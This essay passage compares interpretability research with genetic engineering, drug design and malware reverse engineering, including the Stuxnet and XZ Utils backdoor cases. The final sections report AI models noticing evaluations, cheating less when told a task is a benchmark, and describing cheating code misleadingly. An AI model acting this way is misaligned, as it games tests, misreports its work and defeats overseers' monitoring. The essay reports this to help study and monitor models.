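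DeMeyts doubts that the new insulin was much better for patients than the highly purified pig insulin that the Danish company Novo had sold since 1973. Pig insulin differs from human insulin in one amino acid, which does not affect how well it works. The method made a clearer difference with growth hormone, which doctors had previously taken from human corpses. More than 160 people caught a fatal brain disease from the corpse-derived hormone. By 2008, US regulators had approved 95 genetically engineered proteins as treatments.

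### Why control came so quickly

The genetic code let researchers choose a product and then write the DNA instructions for it, even for an organism that had never made anything like it. Without the code, they could still have copied natural genes, as Cohen and Boyer did, but the Genentech team would not have known what sequence to write.

The researchers also didn't have to invent their main tools. Living things had already evolved restriction enzymes for defence, ligase for repairing DNA and plasmids for exchanging genes. Bacteria copied the recombinant DNA at almost no cost. Interpretability researchers are at least as well equipped as these researchers were.

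A quick and trustworthy test may have mattered just as much. Researchers could see overnight which bacteria had survived on an antibiotic plate, and the result was unambiguous. The team had no such plate for insulin, but it could use an existing antibody test that detected tiny amounts. Psychiatrists testing a new treatment for depression had no test as quick or reliable.

The team also had a narrow goal, which was to make bacteria produce one known molecule, even if the bacteria grew badly. By contrast, a developer who wants a more honest model also wants it to stay good at everything else.

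Recombinant insulin was approved 29 years after the discovery of the double helix in 1953, 12 years after the first sequence-specific restriction enzyme, and nine and a half years after the first successful experiment in March 1973. The 1953 date is the right starting point for measuring how long it takes to get from seeing a structure to using it, because the later dates leave out the years of basic research that made the rest quick.

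Interpretability today does not closely resemble molecular biology in either 1953 or 1970. Biologists had the complete genetic code four years before they had a precise way to cut DNA, whereas interpretability researchers could edit networks from the start and are still looking for a code. The rapid progress after 1970 is therefore a guide to what might happen once they find one, but it is little help in estimating how long that will take.

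### Patients and many-gene traits

Putting a gene into a person proved much harder than putting one into a bacterium. In 1990 doctors treated the first patient in an approved gene therapy trial, a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial in Philadelphia after a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. In later trials in France and Britain, gene therapy restored the immune systems of most of the boys treated, but several developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted its DNA next to a gene that promotes cell growth. US regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

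The method had worked in bacteria partly because researchers could kill the millions of cells in which it failed and keep one in which it succeeded, which doctors can't do with patients. The gene editing used for sickle cell disease partly avoids this problem by changing cells outside the body. AI developers can discard their failures as Cohen did, but only if a test identifies them, and a test could miss a failure that takes years to appear, as the leukaemia did.

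Traits shaped by many genes are also hard to control. Making insulin required two short genes with a known product, while thousands of variants contribute to schizophrenia, and most of the genes involved have other functions. Even if each edit succeeded 99% of the time, only about 37% of cells would receive all 100 edits correctly in a set of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A computer can set a million weights without a mistake, so the difficulty with networks is knowing which changes to make. Farmers have long changed traits that depend on many genes, such as how much milk cows give, by breeding from the best animals without knowing the genes. Developers do something similar when they train a model further on examples of good behaviour. Both methods work, but they can also introduce unwanted traits that nobody was selecting against.

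### Whether networks have a genetic code

Reading a network's weights is like reading the letters of a gene without the table that shows what each triplet codes for. A similar code for networks would have to link patterns to their meanings, and those meanings would have to be the same in different networks.

Features are the obvious candidate, and there is some evidence that different models share them. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on four language models at once. Adapters first translate each model's activations into a common format. When two models process the same text, the overlap between their 32 most active features is

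overlap = features active in both / features active in at least one

and comes to about 0.6. That means roughly 24 of the 32 features are the same, since 24 / 40 = 0.6. Two random sets of 32 would on average share only 0.03 features. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo, which the autoencoder had not seen in training. One shared feature responds to numbers and another to a variety of words for nationalities.

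This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may come from the adapters, which are designed to make the models comparable. Some may also come from the text itself, and a comparison with random networks could show whether it does.

The genetic code also has a fixed list of 64 triplets, and no comparable list of features exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the list depends on the size of the autoencoder, though they think such lists can still be useful. Features also vary in strength, and a feature's effect on the output depends on the layers after it. UUU, by contrast, adds phenylalanine wherever it occurs as a triplet in a gene. Nobody can yet write down a desired behaviour as a list of features and expect a model to carry it out, the way the Genentech team wrote out the triplets for insulin and had bacteria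 produce it.

Biologists could use the genetic code to work out which protein a gene encodes, but not what the protein does in the body or when a cell will make it. Similarly, even with a complete dictionary of features, researchers might know what a model represents but not what it will do.

Researchers could look for a code shared between models much as Cohen and his colleagues tested frog DNA in bacteria. They would take a feature that changes one model's behaviour, transfer it to another model and see whether it has the same effect. The feature would need some translation, because two networks trained from different random starting points arrange their neurons differently. But if an adapter fitted only to ordinary text could also transfer features for honesty or deception, and those features worked in models that nobody had used to find them, researchers would have something much closer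 to a genetic code than they have now.

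## Drug design from protein structures

Biologists can use the genetic code to read a protein's chain of amino acids from its gene, but what the protein does depends largely on how that chain folds. In 1958 John Kendrew and colleagues published the first three-dimensional structure of a protein. They used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow crystals of a protein, send X-rays through them and calculate the protein's shape from the pattern of scattered rays. A protein's structure shows the hollows in its surface, and chemists can try to design a drug that fits one of them.

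Some drugs designed this way have saved many lives. But most drugs that enter human trials still fail, and some fail even though they act on their target protein exactly as intended.

### Fitting a molecule to a protein

The work usually goes round in a cycle:

1. Researchers choose a target, meaning a protein whose activity seems to cause or worsen a disease.
2. They determine its shape. Recombinant bacteria can often make enough of the protein to crystallise.
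3. They look for a small molecule that fits one of the hollows, usually the one where the protein does its chemical work.
4. They make the molecule and measure how tightly it binds and whether it stops the protein from working.
5. They determine the structure again with the molecule in place, look for gaps and clashes, change the molecule and repeat the test.

Chemists describe the strength of binding by a concentration, K, at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. A smaller K means tighter binding. At other concentrations,

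share of the protein occupied = concentration / (concentration + K)

For captopril, a blood pressure drug, *Small molecule angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* gives a K of 1.4 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). At 14 nanomolar, captopril therefore occupies 14 / 15.4, or about 91%, of its target. A drug that bound ten times more weakly would need 140 nanomolar to occupy the same share, and at higher concentrations a drug is more likely to disturb other proteins.

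The binding energy follows from K:

ΔG = RT ln K

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and K is in moles per litre. At body temperature RT is about 0.62 kilocalories per mole, so captopril's binding energy is about −12.6 kilocalories per mole. To make K ten times smaller, a chemist has to strengthen the binding by RT ln 10, only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole. A single well-placed hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between two molecules, can provide that much.

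This lets chemists improve a drug one contact at a time, but it also makes affinity hard to predict. If a computer program's estimate of captopril's binding energy is off by 11%, its estimate of the affinity is off by a factor of ten. Chemists therefore still have to make and test their molecules.

### Captopril and two antiviral drugs

Captopril blocks ACE, an enzyme that helps produce a hormone that narrows blood vessels. According to *Considerations for Docking of Selective Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors*, the drug's designers started from a small protein fragment in the venom of a Brazilian snake. Nobody knew the shape of ACE, but chemists knew the shape of carboxypeptidase A, a digestive enzyme that, like ACE, uses a zinc atom to cut pieces off the end of a protein chain. *Discovery of Inhibitors of Insulin-Regulated Aminopeptidase as Cognitive Enhancers* explains that they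 also knew of a simple molecule that blocks carboxypeptidase A.

Carboxypeptidase A cuts off one amino acid at a time and ACE cuts off two, so David Cushman, Miguel Ondetti and their colleagues designed a longer version of the molecule. It inhibited ACE only weakly. Adding a sulphur group to grip the zinc made it bind about 1,000 times more tightly. They published the design in 1977, and US regulators approved captopril in 1981, 23 years after Kendrew's first structure. Researchers did not determine the structure of human ACE until 2003. *Advances in the structural basis for angiotensin-1 converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors* reports 17 drugs of this type in use today. The designers had relied on an analogy between the two enzymes, which held because both cut protein chains in nearly the same way.

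With HIV, chemists could work from the structure of the target itself. The virus makes several of its proteins as one long chain, and an enzyme called HIV protease cuts the chain into working pieces. Researchers published the protease's structure in 1989, and US regulators approved the first drug against it, saquinavir, in 1995. *Small Molecule Protease Inhibitors as Model Peptidomimetics* presents HIV protease and ACE as model cases of inhibitor design. Besides the structure, chemists knew where the protease cuts and could imitate the chain at the moment of cutting. HIV mutates quickly, so doctors combine protease inhibitors with other drugs. These combinations turned a fatal infection into one that most treated patients can live with.

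Zanamivir, a flu drug, came even more directly from a structure. New flu viruses need an enzyme called neuraminidase to break free of the cell that made them. Researchers had known the enzyme's structure since 1983. In it, chemists noticed negatively charged amino acids close to where a weak inhibitor bound. They gave the inhibitor a positively charged group at that spot, and it bound thousands of times more tightly. They published the result in 1993, and US regulators approved zanamivir in 1999.

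### Thirty years without a drug for KRAS

The protein KRAS switches growth signals on and off in cells. It is on when it carries a small molecule called GTP and off when it carries a related one, GDP. Some mutations keep it on, so cells divide when they shouldn't. According to *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank*, KRAS mutations occur in about 15% of human cancers. Scientists discovered the KRAS gene in the early 1980s, and by 1990 they had a detailed structure of HRAS, a very similar protein.

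The structure mostly showed researchers why KRAS was hard to target with a drug. *Emerging Therapies in Kirsten Rat Sarcoma Virus (+) Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* explains that KRAS has a very smooth surface with no obvious hollow except the one where GTP sits, and that it holds GTP extremely tightly. KRAS binds GTP roughly a hundred times more tightly than captopril binds ACE, and cells contain plenty of GTP, so a drug had little chance of displacing it. Many researchers called KRAS "undruggable".

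In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory found a way around this. One common mutation, G12C, replaces an amino acid in KRAS with cysteine, which contains a reactive sulphur atom. *KRAS inhibitors* describes how the team screened molecules that react with cysteine for ones that would attach permanently to the mutant protein. The team then determined the structure of KRAS with one of these molecules attached, and found the molecule in a pocket that nobody had recognised. *Precision Targeting of KRAS-Mutant Cancers* (2026) calls the pocket transient, which explains why earlier structures had not revealed it. Molecules in this pocket hold KRAS in its "off" state, and they spare healthy KRAS because it has no cysteine at that position.

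The first molecules were too weak to use as drugs, but companies improved them. The drug company Amgen began testing sotorasib in patients in August 2018, and US regulators approved it on 28 May 2021. In the main trial, according to *Treatment Strategies for KRAS-Mutated Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, tumours shrank substantially in 37.1% of 126 people with advanced lung cancer. The median time before the disease got worse was 6.8 months. Chemists had finally blocked one of the best-known proteins in cancer, but the benefit was temporary for most patients. Some cancer cells survive because they have further mutations or other active growth signals, and these cells multiply.

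### Two counts of where new drugs come from

People retell these cases because they succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often design works. A better test is to take all new drugs from a given period and trace how researchers found each one. Two teams did this for first-in-class drugs, which act on a target that no earlier drug had used.

David Swinney, who worked for many years at the drug company Roche, published the first count with a colleague in 2011. They compared target-based discovery, in which researchers first choose a protein, with phenotypic screening, in which they try many compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful change. Among small-molecule drugs, phenotypic screening had produced more, although companies had put most of their effort into targets. Swinney (2025), in *How medicines were discovered*, still maintains that researchers find first-in-class medicines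 "without a blueprint". In 2014 three scientists at the drug company Novartis published a longer count with a different result:

| First-in-class drugs approved in the US | 1999 to 2008 (first count) | 1999 to 2013 (second count) |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules found by starting from a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics (antibodies and other large proteins) | 25 | 34 |
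| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Swinney's team kept biologics separate, while the Novartis team counted 33 of the 34 as target-based, which brought the target-based total to 78 of 113. Counting them this way is reasonable, since researchers nearly always make an antibody to act on a chosen protein. The Novartis team also used "phenotypic screening" only for large searches through mostly random compounds, which had produced eight drugs. The other 25 drugs found without a target came from substances with known effects, such as plant extracts, much as most psychiatric drugs came from compounds doctors already used for something else.

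A count that stopped in 2008 was also too early to judge the main tools for target-based work, which only matured between 1985 and 2000. The median drug took 22 years from the first published idea to approval. Once the count included five more years, target-based work took the lead even among small molecules.

But a drug can be target-based without being designed from its target's structure. Of the 45 small molecules found by starting from a target, the Novartis team traced 21 to screening and 18 to molecules already known to act on the target or a similar one. Only six began with rational design, and most of those started from a substance the target normally acts on. Structures probably helped chemists refine many of the others. For nine of the 33 drugs found without a target, researchers still did not know for certain how they worked.

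The counts show that both routes can lead to new medicines, but not which is more efficient, because neither team counted failures. If companies made ten times as many attempts with targets as without, 45 successes against 32 would be a poor record for targets.

### Where the structure stops helping

A drug has to reach its target before its fit matters. Zanamivir binds tightly to neuraminidase, but very little of it passes from the gut into the blood, so patients have to inhale it. The structure of neuraminidase contains no information about absorption, which depends on the gut. The structure of one protein also can't show which of the body's many thousands of other proteins a drug will disturb. *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* (2026) names unexpected toxicity and lack of benefit as the main reasons drugs fail in trials.

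A drug can also reach its target, block it safely and still not help, if the target matters less to the disease than researchers believed. Merck's chemists used structures of the enzyme BACE1 to design verubecestat, an Alzheimer's drug. BACE1 helps produce the protein fragments that build up in patients' brains. In a trial of 1,958 patients, verubecestat lowered the level of these fragments in spinal fluid by more than 60%, but after 78 weeks the thinking of patients taking it had declined as much as that of patients on placebo. In a second trial, with people at an earlier stage of the disease, those on the higher dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

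In some diseases, the local explanation is nearly complete. Chronic myeloid leukaemia depends on one abnormal protein, which cells make after two chromosomes swap pieces. Researchers identified the protein in 1985, and imatinib, which blocks it, reached US patients in 2001. The drug controls the disease for years in most patients. Researchers could not have predicted from the protein's structure that blocking a single target would work so well in this leukaemia and so badly in Alzheimer's disease.

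Success rates in trials suggest that this is where drug development most often goes wrong. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for the first good evidence of benefit, and Phase III trials try to confirm it in many more patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drugs passed Phase I, 28% passed Phase II and 55% passed Phase III. Regulators then approved 92% of the drugs that companies submitted. The overall chance for a drug entering Phase I was therefore

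0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

or 6.7%. According to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer analysis behind these figures, that chance ranges from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders.

Companies also drop drugs they don't expect to be profitable, so not every failure is scientific. They may also be giving up on weak drugs sooner. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), Norstella's Dan Chancellor says that 38% of disclosed failures now happen in Phase I, up from 32% in 2020, and that trials are not failing more often overall.

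### Eroom's law

Better tools were not enough to make the drug industry more productive. Scannell recounts in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that crystallography, DNA sequencing and automated screening all became much cheaper or more powerful between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, which describes how quickly computer chips improve.

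The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals were then between 20 and 30 and have since roughly doubled, but the average new drug suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. These often have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can more easily tell whether a drug is likely to work. Costs remain very high, at more than $3.5 billion per new drug according to *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which describes the recent trend as a stabilisation. Chancellor reports that the 25 leading companies raised research spending by 45% over five years but brought 32% fewer new drugs into development. He attributes the fall to stricter selection.

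Productivity might have fallen further without protein structures, so Eroom's law doesn't show that they are useless. Scannell thinks the most important cause of the decline is the success of older drugs. These drugs become cheap once their patents expire and still work well, so a new drug has to be better to be worth developing. Companies therefore move to diseases where research has a worse record, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

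In those diseases, the animals and cell cultures that researchers use to choose drugs are poor guides to what will happen in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that this matters more than the number of compounds a company can test. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose researchers test N compounds and take the best one forward. If the test results have a correlation of r with the true benefit in patients,

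expected benefit of the winner = r × (expected top score among N compounds)

where both are in standard deviations from the average compound. With 1,000 compounds, the expected top score is about 3.24. A test with a correlation of 0.4 then yields a winner 1.3 standard deviations above average, and a test with a correlation of 0.5 yields one 1.6 above. To get the same improvement with the weaker test, the researchers would have to screen more than 20,000 compounds.

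### Drugs designed with AI

In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many protein structures from their amino acid sequences about as accurately as experiments could determine them. Its public database now covers more than 200 million proteins, so chemists can often start without crystallizing the protein first. Other programs propose molecules to fit the structures. Scannell expected AI to improve the drug industry's productivity only modestly in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry, which is seldom the slowest step.

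Trial results so far fit that expectation. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials since 2015. Almost 90% of those that completed Phase I succeeded, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past, but only about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) attributes the difference to Phase I depending mostly on the molecule, which AI can improve, while Phase II depends on whether the target matters. Critics add that many of these programmes chose familiar targets and chemistry, which would make Phase I easier with or without AI.

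Newer data show the same pattern. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry did not change. If the industry's Phase I rate rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 10.6%. Doubling the Phase II rate instead would raise it to 13.3%.

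AI can also help choose the target, which would address the harder problem. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out on average 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial has to confirm it.

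### From one feature to a whole model

Drug developers have learned to check separately whether a drug reached its protein, whether the protein's activity changed and whether the patient got better. Verubecestat reached its protein and changed its activity, but patients did not get better. Interpretability researchers can make the same distinction. Suppose they find a feature that is active when a model flatters its users, and they subtract it. They can confirm that the activations changed and that the model flatters less in a set of test conversations. But the model may stop giving praise that people deserve, or it may still agree with users' mistakes through some other mechanism, as a tumour may keep growing after sotorasib has blocked KRAS. Only tests of the whole model's behaviour can reveal these problems.

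Such tests are much quicker than drug trials, but drug developers can eventually observe the outcome they care about, such as whether patients live longer. Before release, AI developers can only observe a model in tests, which stand in for its later use as a mouse stands in for a patient. If behaviour in the tests is only weakly correlated with behaviour in use, developers may gain more from making the tests more realistic than from trying twenty times as many fixes.

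## Software reverse engineering and malware analysis

Software reverse engineers have a copy of the entire system they study, unlike a chemist, who can know the exact shape of a protein and still know little about the patient around it. Programmers write source code, in which quantities have names such as "price", and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can carry out as instructions. This removes the programmers' comments and most of the names. Reverse engineers work out what a binary does without its source code. Security companies employ them to study malware, software written to do harm.

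Interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete description of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, a program written for human readers. On this view, a trained network resembles a compiled program whose source code is lost.

### Weights as a binary

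Chris Olah, who led the study of the car detector, worked out the comparison in June 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The main parts match up like this:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor, which carries out the instructions | Architecture, the general design that determines how the network uses its weights |
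| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, a place in memory with a meaning of its own | Feature, which may or may not correspond to a single neuron |

People can understand a program without testing it on every input. This helps answer a common worry that a neural network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand what it does with all of them. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. But the function's code may be only four lines long, and a person who understands those lines knows the result for every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it does. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, but operating systems are huge too, and people often manage to understand those eventually. Olah expects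 networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program.

A reader learns very little from the line "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers must therefore divide memory into variables and work out what each one means from how the program uses it. Olah argues that finding features is the equivalent task for neural networks, and arguably the central one. Dividing a network into larger modules would help, but a program written as one large function is still readable if its variables make sense.

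Memory is usually tidy, partly because processors handle whole bytes more easily than scattered bits. Networks are often less tidy, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some dog neurons in InceptionV1, for example, also help to represent cars. Olah concedes that this makes reverse engineering much harder. Some researchers doubt that the right variables exist at all. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team questions whether a network's computation consists of such features. Leask and colleagues found that the list of features depends on the size of the autoencoder, which gives that doubt some support.

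### Reading a program and running it

Reverse engineers read a program's code without running it (static analysis) and run the program to watch what it does (dynamic analysis). They run malware in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything important.

Suppose an engineer finds this function in an online shop's old program, where M1 and M2 are places in memory:

1. Set R to 5.
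2. If M1 is greater than 50, set R to 0.
3. If M2 equals 7919, set R to 0.
4. Return R.

To find out what M1 means, the engineer looks for other code that uses it. One part of the program adds an item's price to M1 whenever a customer puts it in the basket, so M1 is the basket total. Another part adds R to the bill just before printing the address label, so R is probably the delivery charge. M2 holds the four-digit code the customer types into a voucher box. The function therefore charges 5 for delivery, unless the customer spends more than 50 or enters the voucher code 7919.

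An engineer who only ran the program could try baskets worth 20, 50 and 51, see charges of 5, 5 and 0, and correctly infer the rule about spending. But trying 1,000 random voucher codes would give only about a 10% chance of hitting 7919. Static analysis can miss things too. If the program downloaded the limit of 50 from another computer each morning, an engineer reading the code could see where the number came from but would have to run the program to learn its value.

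Interpretability researchers do static analysis when they read a network's weights, as Olah and colleagues did when they examined a car detector's connections to wheel and window detectors. Probing, ablation and steering are dynamic analysis because they require running the network. Behavioural testers also run the network, but they look only at its outputs, as in black-box software testing.

### Stuxnet

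*How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet, the Most Menacing Malware in History* (Zetter, 2011) reports that in January 2010 international inspectors noticed something was wrong at Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. Technicians were removing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the inspectors did not know why. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, but ISIS, a Washington institute that studies nuclear programmes, judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that this breakage was higher than expected.

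Some months later, computers elsewhere in Iran kept crashing. Zetter recounts in *Countdown to Zero Day* that this too was a mystery until researchers from a Belarusian security company found malicious files on one of the computers. The company reported the malware, later named Stuxnet, on 17 June 2010. Twenty-six days later, Symantec, an American security company, updated its antivirus software to detect it. On 2 August Microsoft fixed one of the weaknesses through which it spread, but nobody yet knew what the malware was for.

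Symantec's engineers worked out what Stuxnet did mainly by reading its code. By 6 August they could report that it changed the code on small industrial computers that control machinery, and hid the change from the operators. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, first published on 30 September after three months of work by many people, still describes the target only as an industrial system "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". In November, with help from a Dutch specialist in industrial networks, the team identified the devices the code targeted. Physics Today's *Worm disabled Iran’s nuclear centrifuges via their frequency controllers* (2010) reports that these devices set the speed of centrifuges, and that Stuxnet made the centrifuges speed up and slow down erratically. Symantec's engineers later studied an earlier version of Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes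 a different attack in that version, which closed valves at Natanz.

Dynamic analysis on an ordinary office computer would have shown a program that spread and did little else, because the sabotage required particular industrial equipment. Symantec's team could find the sabotage code without that equipment because it was all in the file. The attackers had to put it there, since the computers they wanted to reach probably had no internet connection. But even after reading all the code, the team could not identify the target without knowing which devices the numbers in it referred to and what those devices were used to control. Interpretability researchers could similarly trace a mechanism precisely without knowing what it would do in the company using the model.

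### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor called Jia Tan, probably a false name, who began sending harmless improvements in October 2021 and could change the project's code directly by the end of 2022. In February 2024 this contributor added a backdoor that, on certain Linux systems, would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in.

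The software developer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time. His first public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), lists a failed login as taking 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ Utils and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund also saw errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Engineers working on Red Hat's versions of Linux had seen such errors on 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund's discovery, but the attacker had supplied a misleading explanation and a fix.

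To find the cause, Freund recorded the steps the processor took with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two records diverged. He then stopped the program just before that point and examined it more closely. The half-second delay came from code that searched tables in memory. Freund, who is not a security researcher, published the warning on 29 March, before working out exactly what the backdoor checked when somebody tried to log in. The Linux distributor Debian had gone back to an older version the day before.

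An ordinary test of the login system would have found nothing wrong, because the server still turned away people without a valid password or key. Reading the public source code would probably not have helped much either, because one part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases. Freund found the backdoor by looking inside the software after he noticed a side effect that its author had failed to remove. The Red Hat engineers had also seen a side effect, but they accepted an innocent explanation for it.

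A language model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every word it produces, so hidden behaviour would not slow it down in this way. Developers would have to watch for other oddities, and they should be slow to accept a convenient explanation for any they find. These two cases also don't show that defenders usually win, because backdoors that nobody has noticed are missing from the record.

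### Why no detector is perfect

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can always tell which are which.

For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will delete a file. Suppose such a detector existed. For any program P that cannot delete files itself, we could write a program Q that runs P and then deletes a file. Q deletes a file exactly when P stops, so running the detector on Q would determine whether P stops. Turing showed that no program can do that for every P.

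In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen reached the same conclusion about viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. For any supposedly perfect detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "harmless". The detector is wrong either way, because the program spreads if it is classified as harmless and doesn't spread if it is classified as a virus.

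Antivirus software is still useful because these proofs only rule out a detector that is right about every possible program. Symantec could detect Stuxnet within weeks because it had copies to compare against. A detector may make some mistakes, answer "unsure", or be deliberately strict. A company could approve only programs that contain no instruction for deleting files and no way to acquire one. Every approval would be correct, but the company would also reject some harmless programs that contain a delete instruction they never use. Another option is containment. A web browser, for example, stops a page's code from reading the visitor's files, whatever the code is meant to do.

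A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it when prompts are of limited length. In principle, a developer could test every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 words, which is far too many to test. An AI agent that can run indefinitely and store notes in files is closer to an ordinary program, so the theorem may matter for such agents. Neither the theorem nor the number of prompts rules out deployment assurance for a particular model, but developers may have to reject some safe models because they can't establish that those models are safe.

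### AI systems as reverse engineers

Reverse engineers have long used decompilers, which turn a binary back into something like source code, but without the original names or comments. Language models can now read the result and suggest what each part does. In April 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the decompiled code of WannaCry, malware from 2017. The model analysed it in 34 seconds and found the kill switch that had allowed a researcher to stop the outbreak. Many people had already written about WannaCry, so the model may have learned some of this in training.

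In a harder test in 2025, Microsoft had an AI agent called Project Ire reverse-engineer nearly 4,000 files that other automatic tools could not classify, and decide which were malicious. Almost nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of all the malicious files. Models have improved greatly since then, so its successors should miss fewer. AI systems now also do a kind of dynamic analysis on each other. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by having it review the other's actions, written reasoning or both.

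AI systems may not soon decompile neural networks as well as they decompile software, because they lack comparable training data. For software, anyone can compile a million known programs and get a million binaries paired with their source code. A trained network never had source code to pair with its weights. Researchers can compile small programs into network weights, but the results are much tidier than networks that developed through training.

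### Where the comparison with programs breaks down

Reverse engineers can look up what every instruction does in the processor manufacturer's manual. Interpretability researchers know just as precisely how a network multiplies and adds, but these operations are so simple that knowing them reveals little about the network's purpose, much as the state of one transistor reveals little about *Donkey Kong*. Reverse engineers also know what to look for at higher levels. Programmers divide their work into functions, reuse standard libraries and follow conventions, so an experienced engineer can recognise a sorting routine and move on. Trained networks have no such conventions, or at least none that anyone has documented.

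The difference also affects control. Debian could remove the XZ Utils backdoor within a day because somebody had added it to a program that worked without it. Developers can also go back to an earlier version of a model, but if the model's dishonesty developed alongside useful skills, with no separate code for either, going back would remove both.

In other respects a program is a much better analogy for a neural network than a brain or a cell is. Reverse engineers have complete access to a binary and can rerun it from exactly the same starting point as often as they like. Freund's comparison of two runs depended on this. A neuroscientist who stimulates the same worm twice gets two different responses. An interpretability researcher can come close to Freund's conditions by fixing a model's random choices and changing one thing in the prompt.

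### Programs and models that notice an examination

Some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects an analyst's tools, a problem that biologists seldom face. Freund found that the slowdown disappeared in some set-ups, apparently because the backdoor was designed to make analysis harder. Analysts therefore don't treat the absence of malicious behaviour in a sandbox as proof that a program is safe.

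AI developers now need the same caution. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor and colleagues' technical report, on which that post is based, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

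A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently as a result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from malware. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect information about this moved its results in opposite directions. Models that often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly also tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use.

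*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark for agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. In other environments, Fable 5.2 described its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first mistook some of its cheating for grader errors, even though its code did not match the descriptions.

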